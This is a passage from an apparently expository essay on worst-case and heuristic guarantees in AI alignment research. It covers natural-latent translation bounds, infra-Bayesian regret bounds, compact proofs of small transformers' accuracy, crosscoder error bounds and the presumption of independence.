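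Grouping also requires both agents to divide the world into the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division. The 2023 critique illustrates why this matters with two particles that are always on the same side of a dividing line. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But one could equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the side is no longer redundant because the distance does not reveal it.

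Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division into patches of space that interact mainly with their neighbours. One of the critics answered that physicists might well want to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. A badly chosen division makes the redundancy errors large, which leaves the translation theorem's guarantee true but too weak to be useful.

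### How far the comparison with generalization bounds goes

Generalization bounds improved when researchers used facts about the networks they had trained, such as their compressed size. The same approach works for translation bounds, and in both fields the bounds improve because they cover fewer cases. Splitting the data into halves relies on either half being enough to reveal the concept, and choosing two sensors at opposite ends of a long row works because the dependence between sensors fades with distance.

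A better proof cannot improve the two-observable theorem in the same way, because its constants are already the best possible; only smaller errors or further assumptions can. A better proof could still improve the theorem on deterministic latents, whose best constant could be anywhere from 1.948 to 96. Adding training examples lowers a generalization bound, whereas adding observables raises the bound under weak redundancy unless they are grouped.

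The biggest difference is in testing. Dziugaite and Roy could see how loose their bound of 16.1% was by comparing it with the measured error of 3.4%. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows that Than and Phan's formula cannot be right. If people have labelled a concept, researchers can test a translation in much the same way, by training a classifier to predict the labels from an AI system's internal activity.

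No such test exists for a concept that nobody has labelled. An AI system might discover a useful category of proteins that people have no word for, and nobody would then have correct answers to check a proposed translation against. People also cannot provide labels when they cannot judge the answer, such as whether a plan too complicated for them to follow is safe. A theorem would be most valuable in these cases, but a false premise would also be hardest to notice. Computer-checked proofs guard against mistakes like the one in the resampling lemma, but they do not show that the premises hold for a particular system.

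### The case for worst-case bounds

Wentworth and Lorell want bounds that hold for every distribution and every size of error. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness, but gives a reason to keep it. Wentworth and Lorell hope to combine their theory with methods modelled on thermodynamics, and for that "we need global bounds, and they need to be information-theoretic". Because KL divergence is additive, one can bound the error of a large system by bounding the errors of its parts. An approximation that holds only for small errors would fail here, because many small errors can add up to a large one.

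Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists the worst case as the programme's target and estimates that the programme has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. A reader who asked about the path to applications was told that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably very confused about it. The plan was to work out the core of a theory of agency first, and then make it practical. On this view, the theorems are useful now for showing which conditions matter and whether they tolerate small errors, and could help certify an existing system only much later, if at all.

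The 2023 critics warned against treating the theorems as evidence about real minds. They found it plausible that different systems learn similar concepts, but mainly because of intuition and examples. They also worried that the theory had begun as preparation for experiments but had led to no major ones after almost two years. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, and that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, not to build a defensible case. He defended his informal proofs by saying he had not yet known the right way to handle finite approximations. Computer-checked proofs have since resolved much of the complaint about rigour, but the one about experiments still stands.

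Another reader thought the programme needed more learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can work out from limited data. A theory that claims all minds learn the same concepts should also cover which concepts a mind can learn, and how many examples and how much computation this takes.

Vanessa Kosoy, research lead at CORAL, works on guarantees for learning agents in a programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces a framework that grew out of this programme, beginning with the standard concepts. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for its environment. A set of environments is learnable if some agent's regret, averaged over time, tends to zero in every one of them. Traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo, can make a set unlearnable.

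Guarantees of this kind usually assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel, as a way to address this. A hypothesis in this framework can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that every second bit in a sequence is 0, with no prediction for the others. The agent then plans for the worst possible values of the unpredicted bits. If the hypothesis is true, the agent eventually does at least as well as anyone could guarantee from knowing that hypothesis alone.

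This is still worst-case reasoning, but each regularity the agent learns leaves fewer cases to cover. The guarantee is about the long run, so constants matter less than they do for translation. Suppose an agent's total regret after T steps is at most 100√T, and it can lose at most 1 point per step. The bound is vacuous for the first 10,000 steps, but after a million steps it limits the average loss to 0.1 points per step. The effect of a large constant on the average loss shrinks as the agent keeps learning, whereas the ε of a natural latent may never shrink. Traps are the exception, since later learning can't undo an irreversible mistake made in the first 10,000 steps.

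The work is continuing. Kosoy announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025, and the program for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists Kosoy's talk "Ambiguous Online Learning".

### Proofs about one particular network

Another way to avoid covering irrelevant cases is to prove something about the weights of a single network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for each of 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The transformers had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

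One can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but this soon becomes impossible for larger networks and longer inputs. The researchers therefore worked out how the networks solve the task. They found that a network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, and then copies the numbers it attends to. With this explanation, a proof can skip many calculations if it assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out:

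| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate most of the network's matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

Unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, these guarantees involve no sampling. The researchers know the exact input distribution, so each proof covers one network on all inputs and holds with certainty.

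How a proof handles leftover errors can affect the bound more than the proof's length does. One of the shorter proofs guaranteed 63% accuracy, while a proof of about the same length with a cruder limit on some of the leftover errors guaranteed only 0.0003%. The bounds were also tighter for networks whose weights fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Even a loose bound can be useful here, because the aim is to compare explanations.

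The main obstacle is that small errors compound. Each network calculates attention by multiplying four matrices. For one network, Gross and colleagues removed the parts of these matrices that they could describe simply and multiplied the remainders. The product changed the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85. A standard bound based on how much the product can stretch a vector gives 10.7. Applying that bound to each remainder before multiplying gives 43, because in the worst case each matrix amplifies exactly the errors that the previous one made largest. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to line up. If so, the problem would persist in larger networks.

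Later work has run into the same obstacle. Gross and colleagues had to write a new proof by hand for each type of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle, using a crosscoder, which describes a network's activity at many layers with one list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error limit by the most that the layer can magnify a difference, then adds a new error. If ten layers each magnify differences by a factor of up to 3 and add an error of 0.1, the final limit is about 2,950.

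The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, but vacuous for the full model. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders that raised the strongest feature's share of the total effect on a typical neuron from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by only 20%. Even so, they do not expect current crosscoders to give useful bounds for a whole model.

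In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound a different error. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a language model with a stand-in whose features are easier to understand. Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on how much the two can differ over a range of inputs, including versions with words replaced by synonyms. They also search for inputs that make the difference as large as they can. The true worst case lies between the largest difference they find and the limit they prove, so the limit can be too high by at most the gap between the two figures. In GPT-2, both figures rise in later layers, so the stand-ins do become less faithful there.

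Training one stand-in to have a lower provable bound reduced that bound by about 90%, much as Dziugaite and Roy trained a network to have a low generalization bound. But of the 20 most active features for a given text, only two or three could be proven to stay in the top 20 when the words changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. Their method also checks each layer separately, and the verification software cannot yet handle a full model.

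### Estimates that give up certainty

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with compounding errors by moving from worst-case proofs to "typical-case heuristic guarantees". They cite work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence. Under this presumption, researchers treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revise their estimate, which can be too low as well as too high. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has pursued this approach and funded the compact proofs project.

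The four leftover matrices show how much this can help. If we treat them as independent random matrices with the same sizes and maximum stretch, a typical entry in their product has a size of about 0.25, and the largest difference within a row should be between about 1.5 and 2. The actual largest difference is 1.85, while the worst-case limits are 10.7 and 43.

But if training had lined up the errors in the four matrices, the estimate could be far too low, and the calculation would not show it. The estimate is only as reliable as the search for such connections between the errors. This is a serious weakness when the feared failure is rare, or when an optimiser is searching for situations in which the estimate is wrong.

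For translation bounds, presuming independence would help with one term but not the others. In the flower field with wet soil, the bound includes 0.3 bits of dependence between height and colour that have nothing to do with species, and a heuristic estimate could reasonably leave them out. Redundancy errors cannot cancel the way independent positive and negative errors in a matrix partly do, because they are bits of uncertainty, which are never negative. For the million warning lights, independence is the worst case, and the bound is exact. A lower estimate would need evidence that the errors overlap, as they do for the flips of a single coin.
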